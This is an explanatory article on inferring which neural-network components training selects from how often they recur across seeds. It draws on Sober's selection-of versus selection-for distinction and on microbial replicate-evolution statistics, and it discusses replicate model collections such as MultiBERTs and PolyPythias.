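# Finding what training selects: components that recur across random seeds

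## What does it mean for training to select a component?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data often perform about equally well but differ inside. When training is repeated from many random starts, some internal parts appear in nearly every network, while others appear in only one. Recurrence may be evidence that training favours a part, meaning that the part is there because it helps. Biologists draw the same kind of conclusion when one gene mutates in population after population of microbes, more often than chance would predict. Whether the conclusion holds for networks depends on what "favours" means and on what else could make a part recur.

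### Training runs and their products

At each point in training, the network receives some examples (say, sentences with the next word hidden) and produces predictions. A loss function turns the gap between the predictions and the right answers into a single number, the loss, and lower is better. Some kinds of training use a reward instead, and there higher is better. A gradient step then shifts every weight slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, writes the step as

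s → s − η∇L

where s is the full list of weights, ∇L is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The procedure's usual name is stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because each step uses only a random sample of the data. A training run is the whole sequence of steps from the random start to the finished network, and the copies that researchers save along the way are checkpoints.

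Computers generate random numbers with a fixed formula that starts from a value called the seed. The seed of a training run therefore determines its random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. Replicate runs use the same data, architecture and settings, and differ only in the seed.

A component is any identifiable learned part of a network. It may be a single neuron, which outputs one number, or an attention head, which lets a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) draw on other words when it processes a given word. It may also be a circuit, which is a group of parts that together carry out one computation, or a feature direction. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". It usually takes the form of a direction in the network's activations, which are the numbers its neurons output for a given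 input. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties, so researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, separately trained network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The directions in this set are called the SAE's latents. To find out what a component does, researchers ablate it (remove or silence it) and measure how the loss or some ability changes.

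### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober used a child's toy to distinguish selection *of* objects from selection *for* a property. As Luque (2016) describes it in *From Toys to Games*, the toy holds balls of several sizes and colours, and has four platforms with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these are also the green ones. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, since the balls fell through because they were small and their colour had no effect.

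*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for it. There is selection of a trait when the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whether or not the trait causes the difference. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

In networks, training favours a component when the component grew, or training kept it, because of its own effect on the loss or reward. This does not imply any intention. Like the colour green, a component that is present in every good network but contributes nothing itself is not favoured by training.

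The phrase "grew, or training kept it" includes growth because the toy only sorts balls that already exist and do not change. Luque objects that selection need not eliminate anything, and offers a simulation in which blue balls make two copies of themselves per generation and red balls make one. No ball disappears, and after seven generations there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones. Training is closer to this simulation in one respect, because gradient steps gradually strengthen a useful component rather than sort through a stock of finished ones.

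Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that there is a fact about which of two traits selection was for when the traits always occur together. Every heart that pumps blood also makes thumping noises, and natural selection has no mind with which to prefer the pumping. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that selection-for is a causal relation like any other, and that experiments can reveal it. An experimenter could stop the heart from pumping but leave the noise, or muffle the noise but leave the pumping, and see how the animal fares. Similarly, a geneticist can disable one of two perfectly correlated genes, then the other, then both.

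Sober seems right about this, and his reply implies that counting components across seeds cannot separate two that appear together in every run. More runs of the same kind will not show which of them training favoured. There may well be an answer, but finding it takes manipulation. The balls at the bottom of the toy are likewise always both green and small, so looking at them does not show which property got them there.

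### Other reasons why a component may be there

Drift is change or persistence due to chance, where the alternatives reduce the loss equally well. Two neurons in the same layer are interchangeable before training starts, so chance determines which of them comes to respond to French. One alternative will still prevail in any actual run, but the result is drift because the alternatives had equal prospects.

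Ease of formation is how readily the initialization, architecture and data statistics produce a component, regardless of how useful it is. If an architecture made it very easy for a head to attend to the preceding word, such heads would be common across seeds even if they did little to reduce the loss.

A hitchhiker, or passenger, is a feature that spreads because it is tied to a favoured component. In genetics the tie is often physical. A neutral or even harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one on the chromosome. In a network, features can be tied by sharing weights. Suppose the same weights strengthen a network's response to angry reviews and to exclamation marks. If detecting anger lowers the loss, training will also strengthen the response to exclamation marks, even if that response doesn't improve the predictions.

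By-products, which biologists also call spandrels, are side effects of evolution or training that the finished system does not need. The human chin is a proposed example. In language models, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure tend to have similar representations. *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient by the computer scientist Naomi Saphra, suggests that this similarity could be a by-product of how often the words occur together, as in common phrases like "football match", rather than a representation of grammar.

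A vestigial structure is one that has lost its earlier use, like the human tailbone. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra suggests a possible example in image classifiers, which have neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Networks performed better when experimenters prevented these neurons from developing during training, even though the neurons look essential. This shows that networks can do without them, but it doesn't show whether they were ever useful.

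Components that training favoured earlier still count as favoured under the definition above, even if they no longer help, because the definition is about history. Biologists treat adaptations the same way. Sober calls a trait an adaptation if it evolved because there was selection for it, whether or not it is useful now.

### What one finished model cannot show

Most research on the internals of neural networks treats the trained model as static, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that most circuit analyses examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint, so they can't show whether the same circuit would exist in a model trained with another seed.

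Saphra, one of Biderman's co-authors, has argued against this habit for several years. Her example in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* is a set of attention heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Two groups of researchers discovered these heads in finished models at about the same time. One group observed what the heads attended to, and the other found that removing them did more damage than removing other heads. Saphra doesn't think this evidence settles the question, and she has a separate objection to each kind.

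Observation may pick out a by-product. Training is complicated and poorly understood, and it may leave behind structures that the model does not use.

Ablation may make a vestigial component look important. Suppose the heads form early, and the network later develops a better way of handling grammar that does not rely on them. By then, other parts of the network have adjusted to the heads. If a head outputs noise and another part has learned to subtract it, the two together have no effect. Removing the head leaves the subtraction with nothing to cancel, so the loss rises and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the head was doing important work. Ablation also puts the network in a state it never encountered in training, which can make it behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the component.

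Ablation can also err in the other direction, by missing a component that training needed. A structure may be useless in the finished model but have been necessary earlier in training, as webbing used for gliding may have come before wings. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which Saphra co-wrote, makes the general point that interventions on a finished model can address whether it needs a component when it runs, but not whether it needed the component to learn.

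These arguments show what could go wrong, but not how often it does. A large ablation effect is still decent evidence that a component matters now. Saphra grants in The Gradient that some claims need no evidence from training history, such as the claim that a neuron is active when a certain property is present. But "training favoured this component" is a claim about the past, and even a perfect ablation of the finished network could not settle it.

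### Evidence from a population of models

Saphra illustrates what better evidence would look like with a parable about the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird whose eggs carry markings unique to each mother. European naturalists took the markings for camouflage. Charles Swynnerton proposed instead that they let the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in prinia nests. The camouflage theory rested on looking at eggs, while Swynnerton's was supported by comparisons. The birds that the parasite prefers as hosts have more individualized markings than other nesting birds, and host species that settled on islands without parasites gradually lost their markings.

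Saphra draws three categories of evidence from such cases, any of which can come from finished models or from models during training. Evidence is observational if a model has both a certain component and a certain ability, and correlational if, across many models, those with more of the component have more of the ability. To get causal evidence, an experimenter promotes or suppresses the component and checks whether the ability changes.

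Correlational evidence requires a population, and it is strongest when the members differ at random. Geneticists therefore learn more from studies of adopted children than from studies of children raised by their biological parents, because genes and upbringing vary together in the second group. Random seeds provide this kind of random variation in models. Training again with only the seed changed adds another member to the population. Each training run is expensive for a large model, and Saphra told Quanta Magazine that researchers rarely get to look at more than one run of such a model.

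Correlation reveals little about a component that barely varies between runs, and nothing about one that is equally strong in every run. When Saphra compared 25 language models that differed in their seeds, she found no significant correlation between the grammatical heads and either loss or grammatical ability, and she suggests that the heads may have varied too little. Counting recurrence starts with components that are present in every run, and their constancy is what needs explaining.

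Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat the details of each seed as noise. Those details sometimes matter. They cite work in which runs fall into clusters that generalize differently and use different internal mechanisms. Training could strongly favour a component in the few runs whose solution depends on it, so a component's rarity across seeds does not show that training didn't select it.

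### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Saphra herself says in The Gradient that gradient descent "is not literally biological evolution". The most obvious difference is that a training run has no population, only one network that does not reproduce and whose weights follow a single path. In a population of bacteria, cells with a mutation compete against cells without it, and a biologist can watch the mutation's share rise. A training run has no rival network without the component, so we have to compare separate runs. Each run then corresponds to a whole evolving population, and a set of runs with different seeds corresponds to a set of replicate populations.

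Arthur argues that a system can undergo selection even without a population or reproduction, as long as its features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and each state resembles the recent ones in how long it lasts. He says network training meets these conditions because weights far from an optimum get large gradients and soon change, weights near one get small gradients and change little, and a small learning rate keeps successive states alike. He acknowledges that the variation is not purely random, because the gradient steers it, but argues that the concept of selection still largely applies, since selective breeding steers variation too.

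The concept of selection may apply to both evolution and gradient descent, but selection is harder to detect in gradient descent. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and selection acts on them afterwards, so a biologist can estimate how often a mutation would arise without selection and compare that with how common it is. In gradient descent, the step that produces a change is also the step that improves the loss, so there is no separate mutation rate to measure.

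Arthur's features are individual weights, too, and components are patterns across many weights. For a small step of plain gradient descent,

L(s − η∇L) ≈ L(s) − η‖∇L‖²

where L is the loss on that step's sample of data and ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squared slopes over all the weights. Each weight with a nonzero slope therefore contributes to the improvement. It follows that "these weights changed because the change lowered the loss" is true of almost everything in a network, passengers included. The claim that training favoured a *component* is narrower. It requires that the component's own contribution to the loss explains why the weights moved as they did.

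### From recurrence to selection

Inferring selection from recurrence takes four steps: repeating the training with different seeds, matching components across runs, comparing the count with the number expected without selection, and ruling out passengers, which recur without being selected themselves. In a hypothetical example, researchers train a network with 20 seeds and look for a feature that responds to dates. They need a rule for deciding whether components in different runs count as the same. By that rule, they find the date feature in 18 runs, a recurrence rate of 90 percent.

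Whether finding the date feature in 18 of 20 runs is a lot depends on the null expectation, which is how often the feature would appear if training did not favour it. If the architecture and the data would produce it in 17 runs anyway, 18 is very weak evidence of selection. If they would produce it in only four, chance and ease of formation are poor explanations, and training seems to have selected either the date feature or something that comes with it.

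If a feature for numbers appears in the same 18 runs as the date feature, the researchers have to test the network as Sober would test the heart. They block the date feature during training and leave the number feature alone, then do the reverse, and see which change raises the loss.

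## How do biologists detect selection from replicate populations?

Biologists let identical populations of microbes evolve separately under the same conditions, sequence the DNA, and count the mutations in each gene. They then compare these counts with the null expectation, which is the number of mutations that random mutation would produce and which they know how to calculate for microbes.

### Growing the replicates

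*Experimental Evolution as a High-Throughput Screen for Genetic Adaptations* (Cooper, 2018) describes the standard design. A researcher picks one colony of microbes from a plate and uses it to start several tubes of growth medium. Every cell in a colony descends from the same cell, so the tubes start out almost genetically identical. Each day the researcher moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, keeping the cultures separate. The cells then multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations.

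Mutations arise on their own as the cells copy their DNA. By Cooper's estimate, a culture that grows to 100 million cells produces about 100,000 new mutations on the first day, and about 1,000 of them survive the transfer to the next tube. Most soon disappear. But a mutation that makes cells grow faster gives its carriers a bigger share of the culture each day, and it may end up in every cell, at which point biologists call it fixed.

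Chance can also make a mutation more common, but slowly, so Cooper concludes that any mutation that climbs from one cell in ten million to one in ten within 100 to 1,000 generations must be beneficial. This is too strong for a single mutation, because a passenger mutation can spread by sharing a cell with a beneficial one. The conclusion is much safer for a gene that mutates in many populations, because nothing makes passenger mutations in separate populations occur in the same gene.

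*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) calls this design a parallel replay experiment, after Stephen Jay Gould's idea of replaying the tape of life to see whether it would come out the same. The best-known example is the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE), which Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. He founded six from each of two strains that differ by a neutral marker, as he explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* His group freezes samples at intervals and can revive them later, much as machine-learning researchers can reload a checkpoint.

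Two large sequencing studies cover the LTEE. *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment* (Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues, 2016) analysed 264 complete genomes from the 12 populations. *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations* (Good, McDonald and colleagues, 2017) sequenced the mixed DNA of each whole population every 500 generations, which also lets biologists follow mutations that spread for a while and then died out.

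### Counting hits

After sequencing, researchers count the hits in each gene. A hit is usually a nonsynonymous mutation, which changes the protein the gene encodes. Synonymous mutations change the DNA but not the protein, so most of them should have little effect on the cell.

Synonymous mutations are a useful control. In *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence*, Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues (2012) grew 115 populations of *E. coli* for 2,000 generations at 42.2°C, about the highest temperature at which the populations could persist, and sequenced one clone from each. After excluding one population with an abnormally high mutation rate, they found that 157 of the 634 nonsynonymous mutations appeared in more than one population, while none of the 36 synonymous mutations did. Nonsynonymous mutations were also 5.75 times as common as synonymous ones, after correction for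 the number of sites where each kind can occur. If the synonymous rate is what chance produces, chance accounts for about 17 percent of the nonsynonymous mutations, so the researchers estimate that about 80 percent were beneficial.

Researchers also have to choose whether to count the mutations in a gene or the populations in which it mutated. In the heat experiment, 65 lines had a mutation in the gene *ybaL*, and no line had two. Many of these mutations disable the gene, and once it no longer works, another mutation in it brings little benefit. Five mutations in five populations are therefore better evidence of selection than five in one population, where some may be passengers, so some studies count each gene at most once per population.

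### Comparing the count with chance

Long genes have more places for a mutation to land. If mutations landed at random, a gene twice as long as another would collect twice as many hits. Biologists correct for this with a gene's multiplicity:

m_i = n_i × L̄ / L_i

where n_i is the number of hits in gene i across all replicate populations, L_i is the gene's length and L̄ is the average length of all genes. Length here means the effective number of positions at which a mutation would change the protein. Shoemaker, Polezhaeva and colleagues (2022), in *Seed banks alter the molecular evolutionary dynamics of Bacillus subtilis*, used this measure to compare bacteria that could form dormant spores with bacteria that could not.

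Under the null expectation, every gene has the same multiplicity apart from luck. If there are n_tot hits in total and N genes, the expected number of hits in gene i is

λ_i = (n_tot / N) × (L_i / L̄)

The actual number will vary around λ_i. When hits are rare and independent, it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of such events. The P-value of the gene is the probability of getting at least as many hits as the researchers observed:

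P_i = Σ λ_i^n e^(−λ_i) / n!, summed over all n ≥ n_i

Suppose researchers find 600 hits in a genome of 4,000 equally long genes, and one gene has five of them. By chance, each gene would have 600/4,000 = 0.15 hits on average. The formula gives a probability of about 6 in 10 million that a given gene has five or more hits. Across all 4,000 genes, the expected number with five or more is about 0.002, so luck is not a credible explanation for this gene's five hits.

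Now suppose that the gene with five hits is three times as long as the average gene. Its expected count rises to 0.45, and the probability of five or more hits rises to about 1 in 10,000. That would still be strong evidence of selection if the researchers had singled out the gene in advance. But if they tested all 4,000 genes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, they would expect 0.4 false alarms in total. So five hits, which were strong evidence of selection in the shorter gene, are only weak evidence in this one.

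To limit false positives, Shoemaker and colleagues ignore genes with fewer than three hits and choose a P-value cutoff that should keep false positives to about 5 percent of the genes that pass.

A separate statistic measures whether hits cluster in the genome as a whole. It is the gain in log-likelihood, or how much better the data fit a model in which every gene has its own mutation rate than the null model:

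Δℓ = Σ n_i ln(m_i / m̄), summed over all genes

where m̄ is n_tot / N. The ratio m_i / m̄ equals the gene's observed count divided by its expected count. In the example, an average-length gene with five hits adds 5 × ln(5/0.15), or about 17.5, and a gene without hits adds nothing.

The total means little by itself, because a model with a separate rate for every gene will fit even random data better. Scattering 600 hits at random over 4,000 genes gives a Δℓ of about 1,200. Researchers therefore use a permutation test, in which they redistribute the hits at random many times and count how often the random total reaches the real one. The test detects parallel evolution across many genes, but a single gene with five hits would hardly change the result, so identifying particular genes still requires their individual P-values.

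### What the random draws leave out

Some researchers simulate the null distribution instead of using the Poisson formula. Barber, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability*, grew yeast and the bacterium *Lactobacillus plantarum* for 925 generations, separately and together. For each species, they randomly assigned the observed number of mutations to genes 10,000 times, with longer genes more likely to receive one. They counted a gene as a target of selection only if it had more mutations in the experiment than in any of the simulations.

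A null of this kind, whether from a formula or a simulation, treats all positions as equally mutable, which Cooper considers a small error over short experiments. It also takes the total number of hits from the data, and selection has already influenced that total. Maddamsetti and Grant (2022) warn about this in *Discovery of positive and purifying selection in metagenomic time series*, their reanalysis of the LTEE data of Good and colleagues. They compare chosen sets of genes with random sets, and point out that the random sets do not generally show what would happen without selection.

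Selection can make the test too strict or too lenient. If 400 of the 600 hits in the example were there because they were beneficial, the expected count without selection would be 0.05 per gene, not 0.15, and the test would be too strict. But selection also removes harmful mutations, which lowers the average, so a gene that merely tolerates mutations could look as if selection favoured changes in it.

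Maddamsetti and Grant find clear signs of this removal in the six LTEE populations that evolved very high mutation rates. In all six, a set of 491 genes that the bacteria need, or nearly need, had fewer mutations than random sets of genes. The resulting error seems modest, because in five of the six populations, the number of mutations in 63 genes where mutations appear to be neutral stayed within the range of the random sets. High mutation rates also produce many passenger mutations, which make it harder to see which genes selection favours.

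### The yeast experiment

*Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* (Johnson, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest long experiment of this kind on yeast. The researchers started with 270 populations, each from its own colony, in three environments. They lost 65 to contamination, evaporation and pipetting errors, and followed the other 205 for about 10,000 generations. They sequenced 90 populations at six timepoints. To build a null distribution, they kept the number of hits in each population and reassigned those hits at random among 6,579 genes, weighting each gene by its number of possible nonsynonymous mutations. They repeated this 1,000 times.

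Many more genes had hits in a large number of populations than did in the simulations. The team then examined the genes with hits in at least six of the 90 populations. In the simulations, a gene had a 2 percent chance of reaching that cutoff at random. If that is the average over all 6,579 genes, about 130 would reach it by luck, and the researchers call the cutoff lenient. It is more persuasive that the genes are concentrated in a few functions, including the production of adenine (one of the building blocks of DNA), mating, and control of a growth-signalling pathway called Ras. Earlier experiments had shown that mutations in the mating and Ras groups are beneficial in similar environments.

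Counting mutations by gene can reveal selection that a genome-wide comparison with synonymous mutations would miss, as it would have in the yeast. There, the corrected ratio of nonsynonymous to synonymous mutations was close to one, as it would also be under neutral evolution. Johnson and colleagues think that beneficial mutations raised the ratio, while passenger mutations and the removal of harmful mutations lowered it again.

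The adenine genes also show why a change's recurrence rate does not measure its usefulness. The founders' *ADE2* gene contained a signal that ends the protein too early. This defect stops the cell from making adenine and lets a toxic substance build up. Almost all the sequenced populations acquired a mutation elsewhere in the pathway, typically one that disables an earlier step, so the cell no longer makes the toxin. But five of the 90 repaired *ADE2* itself, as did one population that the team had not sequenced. The populations with the repair became fitter than others of the same strain in the same environment.

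The better solution, repairing *ADE2*, was rare because it requires a change at one particular codon (a group of three DNA letters), while many different mutations can disable one of the five genes that act before *ADE2*. Once a population has disabled an earlier gene, repairing *ADE2* no longer helps unless another mutation restores that gene too, and no population switched to the better solution in 10,000 generations.

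Even so, the five repairs are strong evidence of selection. Their recurrence rate is only about 6 percent, but mutations would be far less likely to hit the same codon in five populations by chance. Johnson and colleagues call this their only strong case of repeatable selection on a specific DNA change.

After showing that selection is at work, they also stop correcting for gene length when they identify its main targets. Several beneficial mutations often competed in their populations, so success depended less on which arose first. A long gene therefore had less of an advantage than the null model implies. This means the length correction may be wrong for ranking the genes under selection, even though it is right for testing whether chance explains a gene's mutation count.

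### Repeatability depends on the level of description

In the heat experiment, fitness rose in every line, to an average of 1.42 times that of the ancestor. The genetic changes behind the improvement were much less alike. Tenaillon and colleagues calculated how much two lines had in common on average:

| Level of description | Average share in common between two lines |
|---|---|
| Exact mutation (synonymous ones excluded) | 2.6% |
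| Gene | 20.2% |
| Operon (neighbouring genes that the cell switches on together) | 24.5% |
| Functional unit (genes that work together, such as those for one protein complex) | 31.5% |

Part of this rise would occur even if the mutations were random. There are far fewer functional units than genes, so two lines are more likely to have mutations in the same unit than in the same gene. The null expectation therefore has to be recalculated for each level. Tenaillon and colleagues tested the larger units and found that they still had far more mutations than expected by chance.

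The rest of the rise occurs because many different mutations can have the same effect. The mutations in *ybaL* included single-letter changes, small insertions and large deletions. From the variety they observed, the researchers estimate that the frequently mutated genes had at least 850 sites where a mutation could be beneficial. Further replicates would keep turning up new mutations, but few new genes or functional units.

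Some of the variation among lines was between two combinations of mutations. Every one of the 114 lines had a mutation either in *rho*, a gene whose protein helps stop the copying of DNA into RNA, or in a pair of genes for the enzyme that does the copying. Lines with one kind of mutation tended not to have the other, and each kind occurred with its own set of further mutations. The two groups were equally fit on average.

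The LTEE follows the same pattern. Blount and colleagues report that all 12 populations became much fitter, grew faster and evolved larger cells. Many of the same genes mutated in some or all of them, but rarely at the same DNA letter. According to an eLife abstract on the LTEE website, the populations' patterns of gene activity are remarkably similar although they have few mutations in common. Blount and colleagues also surveyed 51 evolution experiments and found that replicates often differed least in fitness, more in other traits and most in genes. Exceptions include experiments in which the same genes mutated but the traits varied.

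Some outcomes rarely repeat. One LTEE population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after more than 31,000 generations. The other 11 populations had not done so after 65,000, although the ability is very useful in their environment. Blount and his co-workers replayed the first population's evolution thousands of times, starting from frozen samples taken at 16 points in its history. The ability evolved again only in replays that began from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier mutation must have made it possible.

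### Identical mutations

Exact repeats are usually rare, so the same DNA change in several populations may not have arisen independently in each. Cells may have moved from one culture to another, or the populations may all have inherited the mutation from their shared founder. In either case, a single event would be counted as several independent ones. Sequencing errors can also produce false repeats, because some errors tend to occur at the same place in every sample.

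Johnson and colleagues found that yeast from another experiment had contaminated some of their cultures, and in several cases they noticed only after thousands of generations. When they caught the contamination early, they restarted the population from a frozen sample. Otherwise, they excluded it. In the LTEE, Lenski's neutral marker helps detect some contamination, because cells with the wrong marker would reveal a mix-up between the two strains.

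Barber and colleagues counted mutations more strictly, keeping only the first instance when an identical mutation occurred in more than one population. This prevents one event from being counted several times, but it also discards real parallel evolution. Cooper describes an experiment in which the same change in the protein WspE arose independently in four bacterial populations within 32 to 64 generations.

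Under Barber's rule, those four hits would count as one. In *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli*, Herron and Doebeli (2013) likewise found four cases in which similar but independently evolved bacteria had identical mutations at the same DNA position.

Johnson and colleagues accepted a mutation if nearly all the evidence for it came from one population. They also accepted a mutation seen in several populations if it showed up clearly at two or more time points and was not already widespread at the first. Inherited mutations and recurring sequencing errors would tend to fail this second test, while a change that arose separately in several populations could pass. Accepting only mutations unique to one population could have excluded the repairs of *ADE2*.

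## What counts as a replicate run, and as the same component in two runs?

Researchers who train neural networks have to decide which runs count as independent and when components in two runs are the same. The second decision alone can change a recurrence rate from 48 percent to under 2 percent on the same data. Biologists who grow replicate populations have less to decide, because they know which cultures are separate, barring contamination, and each gene has a name and normally keeps the same place on the chromosome in every culture.

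### What the seed changes

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) defines a training configuration as everything that training needs except the seed. All replicates share the same configuration. In image models, the seed determines the initial weights, the order of the examples, and random alterations to the images, such as flips.

In language models, the seed can also change the training examples themselves. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues shuffled the training documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length. Runs with different seeds therefore train on the same documents divided into different sequences.

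Jordan cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the starting weights makes two runs' predictions differ as much as predictions ordinarily differ between runs. Jordan reproduced the result, though it depended on how long training lasted. But two runs with nearly identical starting weights are still poor replicates for counting components, because the shared weights may cause a component to form in the same place in both runs even when their predictions differ. Each run needs fresh initial weights, and preferably a fresh data order too, since the studies Jordan reviews disagree about which matters more.

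Replicates usually turn out about equally good. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times with the same configuration. The best and worst networks differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test images, but that difference was almost entirely luck. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half of the images were only 0.02 percent better than average on the other half. A component that appears in half of such runs therefore probably doesn't separate good networks from bad ones.

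But some runs go wrong. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias models had sudden spikes in the loss and unusually low accuracy. Before looking for components, researchers should decide whether to count such runs. Tenaillon and colleagues made the same kind of decision when they left out their high-mutation population.

### Repeating the training, the SAE or the analysis

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact (one trained model) from the procedure that produced it. "Training favours this component" is a claim about the procedure, so it needs evidence from several runs of that procedure. But papers that report results "across seeds" have often repeated something other than the training procedure.

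Researchers who report results from several seeds may have repeated only the analysis. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences, recognizes segments that occur twice in a protein. They searched for the responsible circuit with five seeds and kept the components that appeared in at least four of the five circuits. These were 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit, and 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons. The seeds determined only which proteins they used for the search, and the model was the same each time, so these figures measure how reliable the search is. A head that appeared in all five circuits could still be absent from a second ESM-3 trained from different initial weights.

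Other researchers keep the model fixed and retrain the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with different seeds, so each run produces a new set of latents for the same activations. A latent that recurs is evidence about what SAE training tends to find in that model, but the model itself was trained only once.

Retraining the SAE or repeating the analysis on the same model is still useful for measuring how reliable the method is. Suppose an SAE detects a certain feature only 60 percent of the time when the model has it. Even if every model in a population had the feature, researchers who trained one SAE per model would find it in only about 60 percent of them, and might mistake the SAE's unreliability for variation between models. Training several SAEs on each model would reveal that unreliability.

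Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, repeated both kinds of training, using small networks that learn to solve physics equations, such as the heat equation. For each of six equations, they trained three networks, and three SAEs on each network. Latents from SAEs trained on the same network matched poorly. The average cosine between the directions of matched latents was 0.33 to 0.37, where 1 would mean identical directions.

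Patil and colleagues argue that the latents' effects are more stable. For each latent they ablated, they measured the share of the equation's domain that contained 80 percent of the resulting change. They report that the standard deviation of this share across network seeds was below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their main results table gives spreads between 0.11 and 0.33 for all six. The table may combine differences between networks with differences between the physical quantities they tested, but as printed it doesn't support a standard deviation below 0.05.

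Their design also shows how easy it is to overstate the number of replicates. Each equation has nine SAEs but only three independently trained networks, so the sample size is three for questions about what network training selects.

### Runs that share a checkpoint

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrower task. This takes much less compute than training from scratch, so it makes many replicates easier to produce. Sellam and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned each of their 25 models five times on each of several language tasks. This gave them 125 fine-tuned models per task, in groups of five that started from the same model. A component may appear in all five models in a group because the original already had it.

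The replicate populations in evolution experiments share an ancestor too, but biologists can sequence it and count only the mutations that arose later. Researchers can do the same for fine-tuning by searching the original checkpoint first and counting only components that it lacked or that became clearly stronger. The count then reflects what fine-tuning favours rather than what the original training favoured.

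Components that were already in the checkpoint are harder to interpret. If one survives in every copy, training may have favoured it, or fine-tuning may have been too brief to change it.

### The available populations

Two public collections of language models come closest to what is needed to count recurring components. One, the MultiBERTs, contains 25 copies of BERT-Base, a model that fills in hidden words, trained with different initial weights and data orders. Each took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialized chips. For five of the runs, Sellam and colleagues also released 28 checkpoints saved during training, so others can see when a component formed.

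PolyPythias extends Pythia, a family of models that predict the next word. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the original runs, there are ten models per size, each with 154 checkpoints. Models of different sizes have different configurations, so the 50 runs provide only ten replicates for a claim about any one configuration.

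Replicate runs of larger models are scarcer. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of GPT-2 in two sizes, the larger with 355 million weights, and ten Llama-2 models with seven billion weights each, whose intermediate checkpoints are not public. Their own largest models have 410 million weights because they preferred more seeds and checkpoints to bigger models.

### What the number of runs buys

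A component's true recurrence rate is the share of all possible runs of a configuration that would contain it. If this rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of finding the component in all of N runs is p^N. Setting p^N equal to 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/N)

Any lower rate would produce a perfect score less than 5 percent of the time. This value is the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the rate. A similar calculation gives the bound when the component is missing from one run:

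| Number of runs | Lower bound if found in all | Lower bound if found in all but one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A component found in all ten runs could therefore still be missing from one run in four. If researchers excluded the two unstable PolyPythias runs, finding the component in all eight remaining runs would put the lower bound at 0.69.

These bounds assume that the researchers chose the component without looking at the runs they count. But often they find it in one model and then search for it in the others. The first model was certain to contain it, so it shouldn't count. With ten models, only nine count, and the bound falls from 0.74 to 0.72.

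Searching through many components causes a larger error. Among 1,000 components that each occur in 70 percent of runs, about 28 would appear in all ten runs by chance, although their true rate is below the bound. Finding candidates in one set of runs and measuring their recurrence in another corrects this.

For averages over seeds, Sellam and colleagues offer a different tool, the Multi-Bootstrap. It repeatedly draws random samples of both the models and the test examples, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. The spread of the resulting averages indicates the uncertainty. This works well for accuracy or for the average strength of a component. But if a component is present in all 25 models, it is present in every sample drawn from them. The bootstrap would then wrongly put the recurrence rate at exactly 100 percent with no uncertainty, so perfect scores require the formula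 above.

### Why neuron numbers mean nothing across runs

Programs store the neurons of a layer in a numbered list, and it might seem natural to compare neuron 412 in one run with neuron 412 in another. But the numbering is arbitrary. In a simple network with one layer of neurons, the output is

y = Σ v_j f(w_j · x), summed over all neurons j

where x is the input, w_j holds the incoming weights of neuron j, f is a fixed function and v_j holds the outgoing weights. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If two neurons swap places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the network computes exactly what it did before. Random initialization treats all positions alike, so nothing steers a given job towards position 412. The attention heads in a layer are interchangeable for the same reason.

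Latents in an SAE have no natural order or scale either. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, confirmed this by shuffling the latents in copies of SAEs and rescaling their weights without changing the latents' contributions. Matching by direction recovered the original order every time, and all 640 latents tested had the same effect as their originals.

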